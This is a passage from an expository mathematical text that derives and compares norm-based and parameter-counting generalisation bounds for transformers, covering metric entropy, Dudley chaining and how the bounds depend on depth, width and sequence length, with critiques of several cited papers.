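An error in block $\ell$ passes through all the later blocks, so $\alpha_\ell$ multiplies their factors together. If every operator norm is 1 and the activation is the ReLU, $c=5$. Under the proof's bound, an error in the first block of a 12-block network could then grow by a factor of $5^{11}$, or about 49 million. The proof must therefore approximate the matrices in the first block that much more finely than those in the last.

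### How many matrices are needed

We now need to know how many approximate matrices it takes to achieve a given error. The error has to be small on every token of every training sequence, not just on average, because an attention head can put nearly all its weight on any one token. The $n$ sequences of $T$ tokens give $N=nT$ token vectors $z_1,\dots,z_N$, whose maximum length is $b$.

Consider a single column of the matrix first, which is a vector $w$ of length at most $a$. We look for a vector $v$ from a finite list such that $|z_i\cdot(w-v)|\le\varepsilon$ for all $i$. Start from $v=0$. If some $z_i$ violates the condition, add $\pm(\varepsilon/b^2)\,z_i$ to $v$, choosing the sign that reduces the error, and repeat until none does. Each correction reduces the squared distance $\|w-v\|^2$ by at least

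$$2\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{b^2}\cdot\varepsilon-\frac{\varepsilon^2}{b^4}\cdot b^2=\frac{\varepsilon^2}{b^2}.$$

The squared distance starts at no more than $a^2$ and can't fall below zero, so there are at most $a^2b^2/\varepsilon^2$ corrections. Each correction is a choice of token and sign, which gives $2N$ options. The procedure can therefore end at no more than $(2N+1)^{a^2b^2/\varepsilon^2}$ different vectors $v$ across all starting points $w$, so the metric entropy is at most $(ab/\varepsilon)^2\ln(2N+1)$. The number of tokens enters only through a logarithm because it affects the number of options at each correction but not the number of corrections.

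A matrix has $d$ columns, with lengths $a_1,\dots,a_d$, and each column produces one coordinate of the output. If coordinate $j$ is off by at most $\varepsilon_j$, the whole output vector is off by at most $\varepsilon$ as long as $\sum_j\varepsilon_j^2\le\varepsilon^2$. The total number of corrections is then at most $b^2\sum_ja_j^2/\varepsilon_j^2$. Long columns are more expensive to approximate, so it pays to allow them a larger error. The best choice is $\varepsilon_j^2=\varepsilon^2a_j/\sum_ia_i$, which gives

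$$\frac{b^2}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\sum_ja_j\Big)^2=\frac{b^2\,\|W\|_{2,1}^2}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

This is how the (2,1)-norm gets into the theorem. The best choice depends on the column lengths, so the cover has to include rounded versions of these lengths too. Very short columns can be set to zero at little cost in accuracy, and rounding the lengths of the rest adds a term of order $(b\|W\|_{2,1}/\varepsilon)^2\ln d$. For all matrices of (2,1)-norm at most $S$, the result is

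$$\text{metric entropy}\;\lesssim\;\frac{b^2S^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln(dnT),$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant factor. Edelman and colleagues state their lemma for linear maps in this form.

The width $d$ and the sequence length $T$ are both inside the logarithm. With a width of 768, 10,000 sequences and 1,024 tokens per sequence, the logarithm is about 22.8, and doubling the sequence length raises it by 3 per cent. Trauger and Tewari (2023), in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, later removed the dependence on sequence length. They also distinguish norm-based bounds, which have the norms outside the logarithm and the dimensions inside, from parameter-counting bounds, which have the dimensions outside and the norms inside.

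The first preprint by Edelman and colleagues, from October 2021, limited the (2,∞)-norm, which is the length of the longest column, and its bounds had an explicit factor for the dimension. The version published in 2022 instead uses the (2,1)-norm, which is the sum of the column lengths. If only the longest column's length is known, all $d$ columns could be that long, so the sum could be as large as $d$ times that length. The change makes no difference for the identity matrix, whose columns all have length 1. But a 768 × 768 matrix with one column of length 1 and zeros elsewhere has a (2,1)-norm of 1, while 768 times the length of its longest column is 768.

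### Dividing the error budget among the matrices

The cover for the whole network is built from the first block upwards. Pick one of the finitely many approximations to the first block. The $nT$ token vectors that it passes to the second block are then fixed, and the lemma for linear maps gives a finite list of matrices for the second block that are accurate on those vectors. The lemma's limit depends only on the number and length of the vectors, so it is the same for every choice made earlier. The numbers of choices multiply from one matrix to the next, and the metric entropies add up. (The resulting functions may lie slightly outside the parameter class. Replacing each one by a nearby member of the class at most doubles the error.)

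In a transformer with one block, the feed-forward matrix acts on vectors of length up to $\lambda$, so its entropy has an extra factor of $\lambda^2$.

| Matrix | Effect on the block's output | Entropy, without the logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| $W_M$ | $\varepsilon_M$ | $\lambda^2S_M^2/\varepsilon_M^2$ |
| $W_V$ | $\lambda B_M\,\varepsilon_V$ | $S_V^2/\varepsilon_V^2$ |
| $W_{QK}$ | $2\lambda B_MB_V\,\varepsilon_{QK}$ | $S_{QK}^2/\varepsilon_{QK}^2$ |

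The total effect has to stay below $\varepsilon$, and we want the total entropy to be as small as possible. Let $r_i$ be the product of a matrix's effect per unit of error and the square root of its entropy at unit error. For $W_V$, for instance, $r=\lambda B_MS_V$. If matrix $i$ may contribute $\theta_i\varepsilon$ to the output error, with the shares $\theta_i$ adding up to 1, the total entropy is $\sum_ir_i^2/(\theta_i\varepsilon)^2$. This is smallest when $\theta_i$ is proportional to $r_i^{2/3}$, and the minimum is

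$$\frac1{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\sum_ir_i^{2/3}\Big)^3.$$

With two matrices and $r_1=1$, $r_2=8$, equal shares give $4(1+64)=260$. The best shares, one fifth and four fifths, give $(1+4)^3=125$. The same minimisation gives the exponents 2/3 and 3/2 in Bartlett and colleagues' bound for feed-forward networks.

For a single attention head, the effect of the errors is $\varepsilon_V+2B_V\varepsilon_{QK}$, so the metric entropy is at most of order

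$$\frac{\ln(dnT)}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(S_V^{2/3}+(2B_VS_{QK})^{2/3}\Big)^3.$$

An activation function after the head multiplies this by $\lambda^2$. The operator norm of $W_{QK}$ doesn't appear because it matters only when the token vectors entering the head contain errors, and in the first layer they are the exact data.

For a transformer with $L$ blocks and a readout vector, each error is also multiplied by $\alpha_\ell$ and by $B_w$. The metric entropy is then at most of order $K^2/\varepsilon^2$, where

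$$K=B_w\sqrt{\ln(dnT)}\,\Big(1+\sum_{\ell=1}^L\alpha_\ell^{2/3}\,\tau_\ell\Big)^{3/2},$$

$$\tau_\ell=(\lambda S_M)^{2/3}+(\lambda B_MS_V)^{2/3}+(2\lambda B_MB_VS_{QK})^{2/3}.$$

The norms in $\tau_\ell$ are those of block $\ell$, and the 1 in the bracket comes from covering the readout vector.

Compared with this formula, the theorem for $L$ blocks in Edelman and colleagues' appendix has additional factors of $d^{2/3}$ and $k^{2/3}$, where $k$ is the inner dimension of a block, but the proof doesn't produce them. The theorem also multiplies the propagation factors of the earlier blocks instead of the later ones, which makes no difference if all the blocks have the same limits. It also leaves out the effect of $B_w$ on the sum over blocks.

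### From the cover to the generalisation gap

The remaining steps are standard in learning theory. They lead from the covering number to the Rademacher complexity and from there to the gap.

The proof that Rademacher complexity bounds the gap uses symmetry between the training sample and a second, independent sample of $n$ examples from the same source. The expected loss is the average of the second sample's loss over all such samples, so the largest gap in the class is, on average, no larger than the largest difference between the two samples' average losses. Swapping the $i$-th examples of the two samples doesn't change the probabilities, so we can multiply the difference between their losses by a random sign $\sigma_i$ without changing the expected largest difference. Bounding each sample's contribution separately then shows that the expected gap is at most twice the Rademacher complexity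 of the losses.

This bounds the gap on average over samples. When losses lie between 0 and 1, replacing one example changes the worst gap by at most $1/n$, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the worst gap is within a term of order $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/n}$ of its average. If the loss has Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ in the network's output, the complexity of the losses is at most $\Lambda$ times the complexity of the transformers.

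It remains to bound that complexity. For a finite set of $M$ functions whose values on the sample are at most $\rho$ in absolute value, the complexity is at most $\rho\sqrt{2\ln M/n}$. The simplest way to use this is to pick one accuracy $\varepsilon$ and replace every transformer with its nearest neighbour in the cover. All outputs are at most $B_w$, so the complexity is at most

$$\varepsilon+B_w\sqrt{\frac{2K^2}{\varepsilon^2n}}.$$

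Increasing $\varepsilon$ raises the first term and lowers the second. With the best choice of $\varepsilon$, the bound shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

Richard Dudley's method, known as chaining, uses many accuracies at once. Take covers with accuracies $\varepsilon_k=B_w2^{-k}$ for $k=0,1,2,\dots$, and let $f_k$ be the member of the $k$-th cover that is closest to the transformer $f$. At accuracy $B_w$ the zero function is enough, so $f_0=0$, and

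$$f=(f_1-f_0)+(f_2-f_1)+\dots+(f_m-f_{m-1})+(f-f_m).$$

Each difference $f_k-f_{k-1}$ is at most $3\varepsilon_k$ in absolute value. The number of possible differences is at most the product of the sizes of the two covers, so its logarithm is at most $2K^2/\varepsilon_k^2$. By the rule for finite sets, the $k$-th difference contributes at most

$$3\varepsilon_k\sqrt{\frac{4K^2}{\varepsilon_k^2\,n}}=\frac{6K}{\sqrt n}.$$

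The accuracy $\varepsilon_k$ cancels because the finer covers have many more members, but the differences between their members are smaller by just enough to compensate. We can stop when $\varepsilon_m$ is about $B_w/\sqrt n$, which takes about $\tfrac12\log_2n$ steps, or seven for 10,000 examples. The complexity is therefore at most of order $K\ln n/\sqrt n$, so halving the bound now takes only about four times as much data.

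Replacing the sum over accuracies with an integral gives Dudley's entropy integral. Trauger and Tewari write it as

$$\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal F)\le C_0\inf_{\delta_0\ge0}\left(\delta_0+\int_{\delta_0}^{\infty}\sqrt{\frac{\ln\mathcal N(\mathcal F,\varepsilon)}{n}}\,d\varepsilon\right)$$

with a constant $C_0$. For bounded functions, the integral can stop at the largest value they take. With $\ln\mathcal N=K^2/\varepsilon^2$ the integrand is $K/(\varepsilon\sqrt n)$, and the integral of $1/\varepsilon$ is a logarithm.

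Putting everything together, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every transformer $f$ in the class satisfies

$$|R(f)-\hat R_n(f)|\;\lesssim\;\Lambda\,\frac{K\ln n}{\sqrt n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

For a single attention head, Edelman and colleagues summarise the result as a gap of about $\sqrt{\ln T/n}$ times a polynomial in the weight norms. If the norms stay the same, a head needs almost no extra training examples to work with a much longer sequence. They use this to argue that transformers are suited to functions that depend on a few tokens in a long input.

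### What each norm contributes

In the formula for $K$, operator norms appear in the propagation factors $\alpha_\ell$ and as multipliers in $\tau_\ell$, while the size of the cover depends on the (2,1)-norms $S_M$, $S_V$ and $S_{QK}$. The two 768 × 768 matrices compared earlier, the identity and the averaging matrix, spread errors equally, but the identity's (2,1)-norm is 27.7 times larger. A class just large enough to contain the identity therefore has 768 times the metric entropy of one just large enough to contain the averaging matrix.

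The proof could do without separate limits on the operator norms, because a matrix's operator norm is never larger than its (2,1)-norm. But if we knew only that every (2,1)-norm was 27.7, the propagation factor would be $27.7^2(1+4\times27.7)$, or about 86,000 per block, instead of 5. The proof could instead drop the limits on the (2,1)-norms, since a matrix of operator norm 1 has a (2,1)-norm of at most $d$, but the width $d$ would then reappear as a factor in front of the bound.

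How the bound depends on depth is a matter for the propagation factor alone, provided that all blocks have the same limits. The bound is then roughly proportional to

$$\Big(\sum_{j=0}^{L-1}c^{2j/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

| Propagation factor | 12 blocks | 24 blocks |
|---|---|---|
| $c=0.5$ | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| $c=1$ | 42 | 118 |
| $c=5$ | 91 million | $2.2\times10^{16}$ |

When $c$ is below 1, errors from the early blocks fade, and beyond a certain depth additional blocks no longer increase the bound. The bound grows as $L^{3/2}$ at $c=1$ and exponentially above 1. Sakai and Imaizumi summarise the theorem's leading factor as $C_{2,1}C^LL^{3/2}$, where $C_{2,1}$ is the common limit on the (2,1)-norms and $C$ is the propagation factor. This simplified form covers all $C\ge1$, but when $C$ is well above 1 the first blocks dominate the sum and the factor $L^{3/2}$ is unnecessary.

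### Do operator norms of at most 1 remove the exponential growth?

The recursion in Edelman and colleagues gives a propagation factor of 5 when all the norms equal 1, so it does not support their remark that the exponential dependence on depth disappears if the operator norms are at most 1. With $B_{QK}=1$ and $\lambda=1$, the factor is at most 1 only if the product $B_MB_V$ is at most 0.2. Sakai and Imaizumi put the condition on the propagation factor itself, and consider the growth with depth harmless if the network is shallow or the factor is at most 1.

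The factor of 5 is partly due to a loose constant in the softmax lemma. The sum $\sum_tp_t|\delta_t-\bar\delta|$ in its proof is a mean absolute deviation, which is at most the standard deviation, which is at most half the range of the $\delta_t$. So the lemma holds with the constant 1 in place of 2, and the propagation factor becomes $\lambda B_MB_V(1+2B_{QK})$, or 3 when all the norms are 1.

The worst-case factor for a single block is at least 2. Suppose tokens are single numbers and all weights equal 1. A sequence contains one token at 0 and a large number of other tokens, half at $s$ and half at $-s$, with $s$ just below 1. The head's output for the token at 0 is 0. Now raise every token by a small amount $\eta$. The average of the values rises by $\eta$. The token that was at 0 also attends slightly more to the positive tokens, which adds about $s^2\eta$ to its output. The total change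 is nearly $2\eta$. A proof that multiplies the worst-case factors of the blocks therefore cannot give a factor smaller than $2^L$.

The remark is nevertheless true for this model if the activation's Lipschitz constant is also at most 1, as it is for the ReLU. The worst case can't recur in block after block, because attention averages the tokens and so pulls them together. Let $D$ be the largest distance between any two token vectors entering a block, which is at most 2 for vectors of length 1. The outputs for two tokens are averages of the same value vectors with different weights. The scores behind these weights are $x_sW_{QK}x_t^\top$ and $x_{s'}W_{QK}x_t^\top$, and the difference between the two varies by at most $D^2$ as $t$ runs over the sequence. It follows that the two sets of weights agree on at least a fraction $1-\tanh(D^2/4)$ of their total. Only the remaining fraction can separate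 the outputs, so they are at most

$$D\,\tanh(D^2/4)$$

apart. The other steps in the block don't increase distances when all operator norms are at most 1. Starting from $D=2$, the largest possible distance after each block is 1.52, 0.80, 0.13 and 0.0005.

This limits the growth of errors. When the attention weights change, they still add up to 1, so the change only moves weight between value vectors at most $D$ apart. With the sharper softmax lemma, an incoming error $\eta$ causes an additional error of at most $D\eta$ through the attention weights, so the propagation factor is $1+D$. The factors for successive blocks are at most 3, 2.52, 1.80, 1.13 and 1.0005, and later factors are even closer to 1. Their product stays below 16 at any depth, so the bound on the gap grows no faster than $L^{3/2}$.

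The same calculation shows how restrictive the assumption is. After four blocks, all the token vectors in a sequence are practically identical, so attention in every later block averages nearly equal vectors. The argument also depends on the model having no residual connections. With them, the token vectors need not become identical, and the bound on the product no longer follows.

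## What does a limit on operator norms give on its own?

A limit on operator norms alone gives a parameter-counting bound, which grows as the square root of the ratio of weights to examples. The value of the limit affects this bound only logarithmically. Edelman and colleagues kept the width out of the leading factor of their bound by also limiting the (2,1)-norms. Without a limit on a second norm, some dependence on width is unavoidable, but the upper and lower bounds below differ on how much.

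### Covering the operator-norm ball

The $d\times d$ matrices with operator norm at most $B$ form a ball. We want a finite list of matrices from this ball such that every matrix in it is within $\varepsilon$ of one on the list, in operator norm. To build the list, we pick matrices from the ball one at a time, each more than $\varepsilon$ away from all the earlier ones. When no such matrix is left, every matrix in the ball is within $\varepsilon$ of one on the list, so the list is a cover.

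To bound its length, put a smaller ball of radius $\varepsilon/2$ around each listed matrix. These small balls don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $B+\varepsilon/2$. A $d\times d$ matrix has $d^2$ entries, so the volume of a ball is proportional to the $d^2$-th power of its radius. The number of small balls is therefore at most

$$\left(\frac{B+\varepsilon/2}{\varepsilon/2}\right)^{d^2}=\left(1+\frac{2B}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d^2},$$

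and the metric entropy is at most $d^2\ln(1+2B/\varepsilon)$. It is also at least $d^2\ln(B/\varepsilon)$, because the balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around the members of any cover must together fill the ball of radius $B$.

For $d=768$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the upper bound on the entropy is about 3.1 million when $B=1$ and 7.2 million when $B=1000$. A thousandfold increase in the norm limit therefore raises the bound by a factor of only about 2.3.

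The argument works for any norm, not just the operator norm, as long as we measure the radius and the accuracy in the same one. For example, we could use the Frobenius norm or the largest absolute entry.

The cover in the previous section had a metric entropy of order $(S/\varepsilon)^2\ln(dnT)$ for matrices of (2,1)-norm at most $S$. With $S=27.7$, just enough for the averaging matrix, and the earlier value of 22.8 for the logarithm, the two methods compare as follows (leaving out the constant in the norm-based entropy):

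| Accuracy $\varepsilon$ | Norm-based entropy, $S=27.7$ | Volume-based entropy, $B=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,500 | 648,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 million | 1.80 million |
| 0.01 | 175 million | 3.1 million |

The norm-based cover is much smaller than the volume-based one at coarse accuracies and much larger at fine accuracies. But if we know only that the operator norm is at most 1, $S$ can be as large as 768. The norm-based entropy is then 13 million even at $\varepsilon=1$, so counting parameters gives a smaller bound at every accuracy in the table.

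### From one matrix to a deep transformer

Suppose a network has $P$ weights, and that changing its matrices by a total of $\varepsilon$ changes its output by at most $K\varepsilon$. Here $K$ is the Lipschitz constant with respect to the weights. To approximate the output to within $\varepsilon$, we need the weights to within $\varepsilon/K$, which gives a metric entropy of about

$$P\,\ln\!\left(1+\frac{2BK}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

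$K$ can grow exponentially with depth, but its logarithm grows only linearly. The entropy rises slowly enough as $\varepsilon$ shrinks that Dudley's integral converges at zero, so no factor of $\ln n$ appears. The gap is therefore of order $\sqrt{P\ln(BK)/n}$.

Bai and colleagues carried this out for transformers with residual connections and several attention heads. Their transformers use a ReLU divided by the sequence length instead of the softmax, a choice they describe as a technical convenience. For a transformer with $L$ layers and $H$ heads per layer, their norm is

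$$\|\theta\|=\max_{\ell\le L}\Big\{\max_{h\le H}\big\{\|W_{Q,h}^{(\ell)}\|_2,\|W_{K,h}^{(\ell)}\|_2\big\}+\sum_{h=1}^H\|W_{V,h}^{(\ell)}\|_2+\|W_1^{(\ell)}\|_2+\|W_2^{(\ell)}\|_2\Big\},$$

where $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the two feed-forward matrices. The parameter class contains every weight setting with $\|\theta\|\le B$.

Residual connections let token vectors grow from layer to layer, so the theorem adds a clipping step after each layer. Clipping shrinks any token vector longer than a radius $\rho$ to length $\rho$, which keeps $K$ finite. The radius is chosen large enough that clipping doesn't affect the transformers of interest on typical inputs.

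Within this radius, one layer multiplies an incoming error by at most $(1+B^2)(1+B^3\rho^2)$. With $B=10$ and $\rho=1$ this is about 100,000 per layer, or $10^{55}$ over eleven layers. Only the natural logarithm of this factor, about 127, enters the bound here, whereas the factor itself would make a norm-based bound useless.

The resulting theorem (their Theorem 20) concerns the transformer $\hat f$ with the lowest training loss in the class $\mathcal F$. The loss is half the squared error, and the predictions are clipped to lie between $-B_y$ and $B_y$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

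$$R(\hat f)\le\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}R(f)+O\!\left(B_y^2\sqrt{\frac{L^2\,(Hd^2+d\,d_{\mathrm{ff}})\,\iota+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right),\qquad \iota=\ln(2+\max\{B,\rho,B_y\}),$$

where $d_{\mathrm{ff}}$ is the inner width of the feed-forward step. The number of weights is $P=L(3Hd^2+2d\,d_{\mathrm{ff}})$, which accounts for one of the two factors of $L$. The other comes from $\ln K$.

The volume argument shows why Bai and colleagues could choose this norm for convenience. Using the Frobenius norm instead would change $B$ by at most a factor of about $\sqrt d$ per matrix, and that factor would also end up inside the logarithm.

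### What the bound amounts to for a network like GPT-2

Take 12 layers, 12 heads, width 768 and an inner feed-forward width of 3,072, the dimensions of the smallest GPT-2. Then

$$L^2(Hd^2+d\,d_{\mathrm{ff}})=144\times(7{,}077{,}888+2{,}359{,}296)\approx1.36\text{ billion}.$$

The table shows the effect of raising the norm limit, assuming $B$ is larger than $\rho$ and $B_y$. The second column leaves out the unknown constant and $B_y^2$. The previous section's proof multiplies an error in the first of 12 blocks by a factor, and the last column shows how that factor grows if every matrix has operator norm $B$.

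| Norm limit $B$ | Sequences needed to bring the square root down to 1 | Bound, relative to $B=10$ | Error factor in the norm-based proof, relative to $B=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 billion | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 6.3 billion | 1.36 | about $10^{33}$ |
| 1,000 | 9.4 billion | 1.67 | about $10^{66}$ |

The parameter-counting bound is much more stable, but it is therefore nearly the same for networks with small weights and networks with large ones. If operator norms were ten times as large after training on random labels as after training on real labels, the bound would rise by only about a third, but the generalisation gap that Zhang and colleagues measured was several times as large with random labels.

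We can get figures of this size without a norm limit. In Bai and colleagues' model every head has full-width matrices, so the example network has about 311 million weights, compared with about 85 million in the blocks of the actual GPT-2. At 32 bits per weight, the finite-class bound from the first section requires about 3.5 billion examples, whatever the norms. Theorem 20 requires 3.4 billion at $B=10$ before we include its constant.

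### Does the bound grow with depth as $L$ or as $\sqrt L$?

Sakai and Imaizumi also consider a class with limits on the operator norms alone. In their model, which has one head and three $d\times d$ matrices per block, the gap is of order

$$d\sqrt{\frac{L\ln(nT)}{n}}.$$

The model has $3Ld^2$ weights apart from the readout vector, so this is again a parameter-counting bound. But it grows only as $\sqrt L$, whereas Bai and colleagues' bound grows as $L$.

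The difference comes from a logarithm that Sakai and Imaizumi leave out. They obtain the result as a special case of a bound for matrices of limited rank, since a $d\times d$ matrix never has rank above $d$. The leading factor of their full theorem for a common Schatten index $p$ (Theorem D.9) is

$$\Big(\sum_{\ell=1}^L\alpha_\ell^{\frac{2p}{3p+2}}\,\Gamma_\ell\Big)^{\frac{3p+2}{2(p+2)}}d^{\frac{p+1}{p+2}},$$

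where $\alpha_\ell$ is the product of the propagation factors of the blocks after block $\ell$. At $p=0$, $\Gamma_\ell$ is the sum of the three rank limits in that block, here $3d$. The exponent of $\alpha_\ell$ is then zero, so the propagation factors disappear and the expression becomes $d\sqrt{3L}$.

However, the appendix drops all logarithms except those involving $n$ and $T$. Covering a matrix in block $\ell$ to accuracy $\varepsilon_\ell$ takes an entropy of order $d^2\ln(1/\varepsilon_\ell)$, and an error in that block can grow by a factor of $\alpha_\ell$ before it reaches the output. We therefore need $\varepsilon_\ell$ to be proportional to $1/\alpha_\ell$. If every block has propagation factor $c>1$, then $\ln\alpha_\ell=(L-\ell)\ln c$, and adding this up over the blocks gives

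$$\sum_{\ell=1}^L\ln\alpha_\ell=\frac{L(L-1)}2\ln c.$$

The total entropy is then of order $d^2L^2\ln c$, and the gap grows as $L$, which agrees with Bai and colleagues. For $c=5$, the average of $\ln\alpha_\ell$ is about 9 in a network of 12 blocks and about 80 in a network of 100. Growth as $L$ is still a large improvement on the factor $C^LL^{3/2}$ that Sakai and Imaizumi attribute to earlier norm-based bounds.

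The $\sqrt L$ rate does hold, up to a logarithm of $L$, if errors don't keep growing with depth. For instance, if all operator norms are at most 1 and the activation is the ReLU, the product of the propagation factors stays below 16 in this model, by the argument at the end of the previous section. The omitted logarithm is then at most 2.8 for each block.

In general, the extra factor may not be an artefact of the proof. Yang and colleagues' nearly tight VC bound for hard attention also grows roughly as $LP$, the product that appears in Theorem 20. But their bound covers unrestricted weights, so it doesn't show whether the factor is necessary for softmax transformers with bounded weights.

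### Some dependence on width is unavoidable

A small example shows why the width can't disappear. Let each input be a pair $(a,b)$ of numbers from 1 to $k$, and let the function be $f(a,b)=W_{ab}$, the corresponding entry of a $k\times k$ matrix with operator norm at most 1. Suppose that the $n$ training inputs contain every pair equally often. To compute the Rademacher complexity, add up the random signs for each pair and write the totals into a matrix $G$. The complexity is then

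$$\frac1n\,\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{\|W\|_2\le1}\sum_{a,b}W_{ab}G_{ab}\Big].$$

For a given $G$, the supremum equals the sum of the singular values of $G$. This matrix has $k$ singular values, and for large $k$ their average is about $0.85\sqrt{n/k}$. The complexity is therefore about

$$0.85\sqrt{\frac kn}.$$

If we limit the Frobenius norm to 1 instead, the supremum is the Frobenius norm of $G$, which is about $\sqrt n$. The complexity is then only about $1/\sqrt n$ and does not depend on $k$. The limit on the operator norm allows the matrix to have $k$ perpendicular directions, each with singular value 1, and it can use all of them to fit the signs.

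A single attention head can reproduce this example, because attention scores are themselves entries of a matrix in the right coordinates. Give each sequence two tokens. The first is the coordinate vector for $a$. The second is the sum of the coordinate vector for $b$, taken from a separate block of coordinates, and one extra coordinate vector, scaled to length 1. Choose $W_{QK}$ so that the first token has a score of 0 with itself and $W_{ab}/\sqrt2$ with the second token. Let $W_V$ keep only the extra coordinate. After a feed-forward step that changes nothing, the output is

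$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{1}{1+\exp(-W_{ab}/\sqrt2)}\approx\frac1{2\sqrt2}+\frac{W_{ab}}8.$$

All the operator norms are at most 1 and the width is $d=2k+1$. The constant term doesn't affect the Rademacher complexity, so the class has complexity at least about $0.07\sqrt{d/n}$ when $d$ is large. Any bound on the generalisation gap that uses Rademacher complexity and assumes only operator-norm limits must therefore contain a factor of at least order $\sqrt d$.

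Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2018) proved a lower bound of this kind for feed-forward networks, in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*. They limit each weight matrix in a Schatten norm, which is the $p$-th root of the Schatten quantity. As $p$ grows, this norm approaches the operator norm. For networks of width $h$, their lower bound on the complexity contains the factor

$$h^{\max\{0,\;1/2-1/p\}}.$$

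This factor disappears at $p=2$, the Frobenius norm. At width 768, it is 5.3 for $p=4$ and 27.7 for the operator norm.

The lower bound has a factor of $\sqrt d$, and the parameter-counting bound has a factor of $d$, which is 27.7 times larger at this width. In the single-matrix example, $\sqrt d$ is the correct order. A $k\times k$ matrix of operator norm 1 has a Frobenius norm of at most $\sqrt k$, so the complexity is at most $\sqrt{k/n}$ and the volume argument overestimates it.

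### Why theorists still use these classes

Papers that prove a good transformer exists by constructing one also need an entropy bound for a class that contains it. A large norm in the construction increases this bound little, because the entropy depends on the norm only logarithmically.

Bai and colleagues apply Theorem 20 to in-context linear regression, using the gradient-descent construction mentioned earlier. Suppose each sequence contains $m$ examples with $q$-dimensional inputs and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $\kappa$ measure how unevenly the inputs vary across directions. The construction has three heads per layer, a depth of order $\kappa$ up to logarithms, and a norm of order $\sqrt{\kappa q}$. After training on $n$ sequences, the loss exceeds that of the best linear rule by at most about

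$$\frac{\kappa q}{\sqrt n}+\frac{q\sigma^2}{m},$$

again up to logarithms. The second term is the usual price of estimating $q$ coefficients from $m$ examples. The first falls below it once $n$ is of order $\kappa^2m^2/\sigma^4$. (The paper gives $\kappa^2m/\sigma^2$, which doesn't follow from its formula.) With $\kappa=1$, $\sigma=0.5$ and $m=100$, this is 160,000 sequences if we ignore constants and logarithms.

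Errors also grow far more slowly in the constructed transformer than in the worst case in its class. Gradient descent with a suitable step size on a convex function doesn't magnify differences between two starting points, so the errors of successive layers only add up. But the theorem has to cover every transformer with the same norm, including those in which errors explode, so its bound has an extra factor of $L$ under the square root.

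*Transformers are Minimax Optimal Nonparametric In-Context Learners* (Kim, Nakamaki and Suzuki, 2024) studies in-context regression where the unknown function need not be linear. The model uses a deep network to compute $K$ features of each input, then applies one linear attention layer with a $K\times K$ matrix of bounded operator norm. The matrix contributes $K^2\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ to the entropy, and the feature network adds another term. With $N_{\mathrm{task}}$ training tasks, the error from pretraining is of order entropy divided by $N_{\mathrm{task}}$, rather than the square root of that ratio. Squared error allows this faster rate because the excess loss of a model varies less from sample to sample when the model is close to the truth.

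More features approximate the unknown function better but are harder to learn. If the squared features add up to at most order $K$ at every input, the error from the attention matrix and the $m$ examples in the prompt is, up to logarithms, of order

$$\frac{K^2}{N_{\mathrm{task}}}+\frac Km+K^{-2s},$$

where $s$ describes how quickly the neglected features become unimportant. With $s=1$ and $m=1000$, the last two terms balance at $K=10$. The first is then no larger if there are at least 10,000 tasks. The operator norm of the attention matrix plays no part in this trade-off because it is a constant.

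In ordinary regression, the norm may have to grow as the target error shrinks. Shi and Liao (2026), in *Learning Theory of Transformers*, approximate a function on a $q$-dimensional cube with a transformer of two blocks. The tokens stand for points spread over the cube, and attention averages the function's values at the points nearest to the input. The softmax has to be sharp to keep this average local, and a sharper softmax requires larger weights. For functions with smoothness $\alpha\le1$ (values at distance $t$ differ by at most a multiple of $t^\alpha$), an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $\varepsilon^{-q/\alpha}$ weights. Their theorem allows individual weights as large as order $\varepsilon^{-2q/\alpha}\ln(1/\varepsilon)$.

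They limit the largest entry instead of the operator norm, but the volume argument works the same way for both. The logarithm of the largest permitted weight is only of order $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, so the entropy stays close to the number of weights. Balancing a squared approximation error of $\varepsilon^2$ against an estimation error of about $\varepsilon^{-q/\alpha}/n$ gives a total error of about

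$$n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+q)},$$

which is the rate that Shi and Liao prove, up to a logarithm, and is nearly the best that any method can achieve for such functions. A bound that grew as a power of the weights would give a slower rate. With a million examples and $\alpha=1$, the rate is 0.001 for two-dimensional inputs and 0.1 for ten-dimensional ones, leaving out constants.

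## Can the dependence on sequence length, depth and width be removed?

The bounds can be made completely independent of sequence length, and the exponential factor in depth can be reduced or even removed. Each improvement makes the bound worse in another way, usually by strengthening its dependence on width. As the previous section showed, the dependence on width can't be removed if we bound only the operator norms.

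### Sequence length

Edelman and colleagues' bound contains the logarithm of the sequence length because their cover builds each approximate matrix from the $nT$ training tokens. Trauger and Tewari build it from a list of matrices that doesn't depend on the data. The list contains the zero matrix and every matrix whose only nonzero entry is $\pm S$. Let $W$ be a $d\times d$ matrix with (1,1)-norm at most $S$. Suppose we draw a matrix from the list at random, choosing the one with $\pm S$ in position $(i,j)$, with the sign of $W_{ij}$, with probability $|W_{ij}|/S$, and the zero matrix with any remaining probability. The expected value of the draw is $W$.

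Now average $k$ independent picks. The expected squared Frobenius distance from $W$ is at most $S^2/k$, so at least one set of $k$ picks comes that close. For token vectors of length at most $b$, the output error is then at most $bS/\sqrt k$, and $k=b^2S^2/\varepsilon^2$ picks bring it down to $\varepsilon$. Each pick has $2d^2+1$ possible results, so

$$\text{metric entropy}\le\frac{b^2S^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln(2d^2+1).$$

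The same approximations work for every token vector of norm at most $b$, whether or not it occurs in the training data, so the dependence on $n$ and $T$ disappears.

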